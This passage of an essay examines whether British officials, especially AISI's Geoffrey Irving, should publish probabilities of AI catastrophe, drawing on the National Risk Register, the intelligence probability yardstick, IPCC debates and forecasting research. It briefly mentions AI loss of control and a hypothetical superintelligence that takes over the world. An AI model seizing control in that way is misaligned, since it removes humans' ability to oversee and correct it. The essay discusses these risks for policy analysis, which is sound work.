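A general rule against officials giving probabilities can't explain Irving's refusal, because the British government publishes likelihoods for many disasters in its National Risk Register. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk and place its likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. These likelihoods usually cover five years, or two for deliberate attacks. The 2023 edition gave a pandemic a 5% to 25% chance.

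The 2023 register included AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a single event, and gave it no likelihood score. The 2025 edition concentrated on sudden emergencies and left chronic risks to a separate analysis. Some harms that AI could worsen, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, do have scores.

The register's method could in principle cover an AI catastrophe. LEAP's median estimates for mass death from AI by 2030 were 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. The first figure would fall in the register's lowest likelihood band, and the second on the border between the next two. Severity would be harder to show, because the register's top category for deaths starts at just over 1,000. Officials also have no historical record of AI catastrophes to start from, as they do for pandemics.

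British intelligence analysts have a way of expressing judgements about events without such a record. They use a "probability yardstick" that gives each phrase a numerical range and leaves gaps between the ranges:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
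| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The yardstick suits questions such as whether a foreign army will attack, but works badly for the risk of extinction. The sceptics' 0.12% in the 2023 collaboration and the AI experts' 3% in the 2022 tournament would both count as a "remote chance", although the second is 25 times the first. The concerned group's 20% would count as "highly unlikely", which would give a minister little sense of a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

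In February 2024, a House of Lords committee concluded that existential risks from AI were almost certain not to appear within three years, and "highly likely" not to do so within a decade. If "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, as it does on the yardstick, the remaining risk within a decade is 10% to 20%. That is about as high as the Hubinger estimate that alarmed so many people in 2026. The committee can hardly have meant this, since it was trying to reassure its readers.

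### The climate panel's scenarios

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has long argued over when experts should give probabilities. In 2000 it published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions without saying how likely any of them was. The next year it used them to project warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C by 2100. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers needed to know how likely the high end was, and would make up their own probabilities if experts didn't provide them.

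Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices. Scientists can't rerun a century of politics and count the results, as they can with a physical measurement. The IPCC does give probabilities for many physical findings, using "likely" for a chance of at least 66%.

Publishing an estimate of AI risk can change the risk itself, especially when the person giving the estimate advises a government that could affect the outcome. Suppose an official thinks the risk is 20% without an international treaty and 5% with one, and that a treaty has a 50% chance. The overall risk is then 12.5%. If ministers find this figure reassuring and stop negotiating, so that the chance of a treaty falls to 20%, the risk rises to 17% and the published estimate becomes too low.

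A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that this problem is worse for AI than for the climate. Climate scientists can compare policies with a hypothetical world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they ask, so it is unclear what "no safety measures" would mean.

An official could avoid part of the problem by publishing both conditional figures, 20% and 5%, without the overall 12.5%. This would also show how much the treaty would reduce the risk. But the two figures would still be personal judgements that the official had to defend.

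Schneider was right about what would happen without expert probabilities. In 2001 the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7°C and 4.9°C. Later, many researchers presented a pathway with very high emissions as "business as usual", although its designers had not called it the most likely future. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this habit in *Nature* and called for clearer statements of likelihood. In its 2021 report, the IPCC noted that the likelihood of such high emissions was low.

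The *International AI Safety Report*, for which AISI provides the secretariat, has so far described disagreement in words. Its first full edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others considered it likely, and a third group saw a modest risk that deserved attention because losing control would be so severe. This account is fair, and it doesn't require any government to endorse a number. But readers can't tell how many experts held each view, or whether "modest" meant 1% or 10%.

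### Numbers and words in intelligence

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, discovered in 1951 how differently people could read such words. His office had written that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

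Kent proposed fixed meanings, such as about 75% for "probable", but many of his colleagues resisted. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought numbers implied more precision than the evidence allowed.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker, Mellers and colleagues, 2018) tested whether precise numbers contain useful information by rounding nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events to the broad categories that intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy, so the precise figures had contained real information. But the questions were resolved fairly soon, so the result doesn't show that anyone can tell a 10% chance of extinction from a 15% one.

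In experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*) found that those who read numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who read verbal ones. This is evidence against the fear that officials will treat a number as certain and rush to act. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the weaker forecasters.

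The research therefore gives a cautious official more reason to worry about producing a number than about how ministers would use it. It is less reassuring about how the public would react, since the participants were professionals and newspapers did not report their estimates.

### What Irving said after he left

Irving left AISI in 2026 to move back to California for family reasons, and expected to stay on as an adviser. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported on 15 June that researchers from AISI's alignment team had joined others to form a nonprofit, then called Sequent and now Resolution. Its launch post has the heading "Alignment is not on track". The founders wanted to stay independent partly because "we might need to yell". If their research found only obstacles, it would be "easier to be loud from the outside". They were comparing independence with joining an AI company, but the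 point also applies to working for a government.

Two weeks later, Irving told Reed that he expected superintelligence within two to three years, the kind of estimate he had refused to give in March. He also said the world should slow down AI development "now". His answer on slowing down was a policy recommendation as well as a forecast, and a serving official could hardly have made it unless ministers agreed.

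Irving still gave no probability of catastrophe, and Reed didn't ask for one. The only similar figure in the full 80,000 Hours transcript is a hypothetical 20%. To illustrate why developers may get no second attempt at alignment, Irving asked Reed to imagine that 20% of attempts to build superintelligence produce a weak model and 20% produce one that takes over the world. A careless reader could mistake the second 20% for his P(doom).

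In October he put the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. This suggests that he had stayed silent in large part because of his job. If he had thought any such number was meaningless, he would probably have kept refusing. Secrecy also looks like a less important reason, because civil servants must still protect official information after they leave. However, AI had advanced a good deal in the seven months since March, so he may not have had the same figure in mind then.

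### The costs of silence

People who don't get a number from an official tend to supply their own, as Labenz did. Someone who heard only that AISI viewed loss of control as a potential catastrophic risk could have imagined a probability of 1% or 90%. With the illustrative costs used earlier, a pause in AI development would be worthwhile at 90% but not at 1%.

Ministers may lose less than the public does when a civil servant declines to give a number publicly. Irving wrote that much of AISI's influence on policy was behind the scenes, so he could have given ministers figures in private. But if ministers relied on a private estimate, neither Parliament nor outside experts could question it.

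AISI could publish forecasts that are easier to defend than a P(doom). It already estimates how fast AI's hacking abilities are growing and revises the figure when new results arrive. Forecasting when AI will reach specific levels of ability would give its staff a public track record. The institute could also ask its researchers for conditional estimates of catastrophe and publish the range anonymously, so that no single official had to defend a figure. Newspapers would probably quote the highest estimate, but readers would at least see how much the researchers disagreed.

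Labenz mentioned a friend's advice to talk less about what the probabilities are and more about how to shift them. AISI's work on safeguards fits this advice, and much of it is useful at almost any level of risk. But governments also have to decide how much to spend, which requires some view of how large the risk is. By May 2026 the British government had committed £360 million to AISI. Suppose this spending removes one thousandth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 68 million or so people in Britain, and that preventing one death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure British transport planners use. This benefit alone then justifies the spending if the risk is above about 0.26%. Ministers never had to state such a figure, and AISI has other benefits, but anyone who defends the budget mainly as protection against extinction is relying on one.
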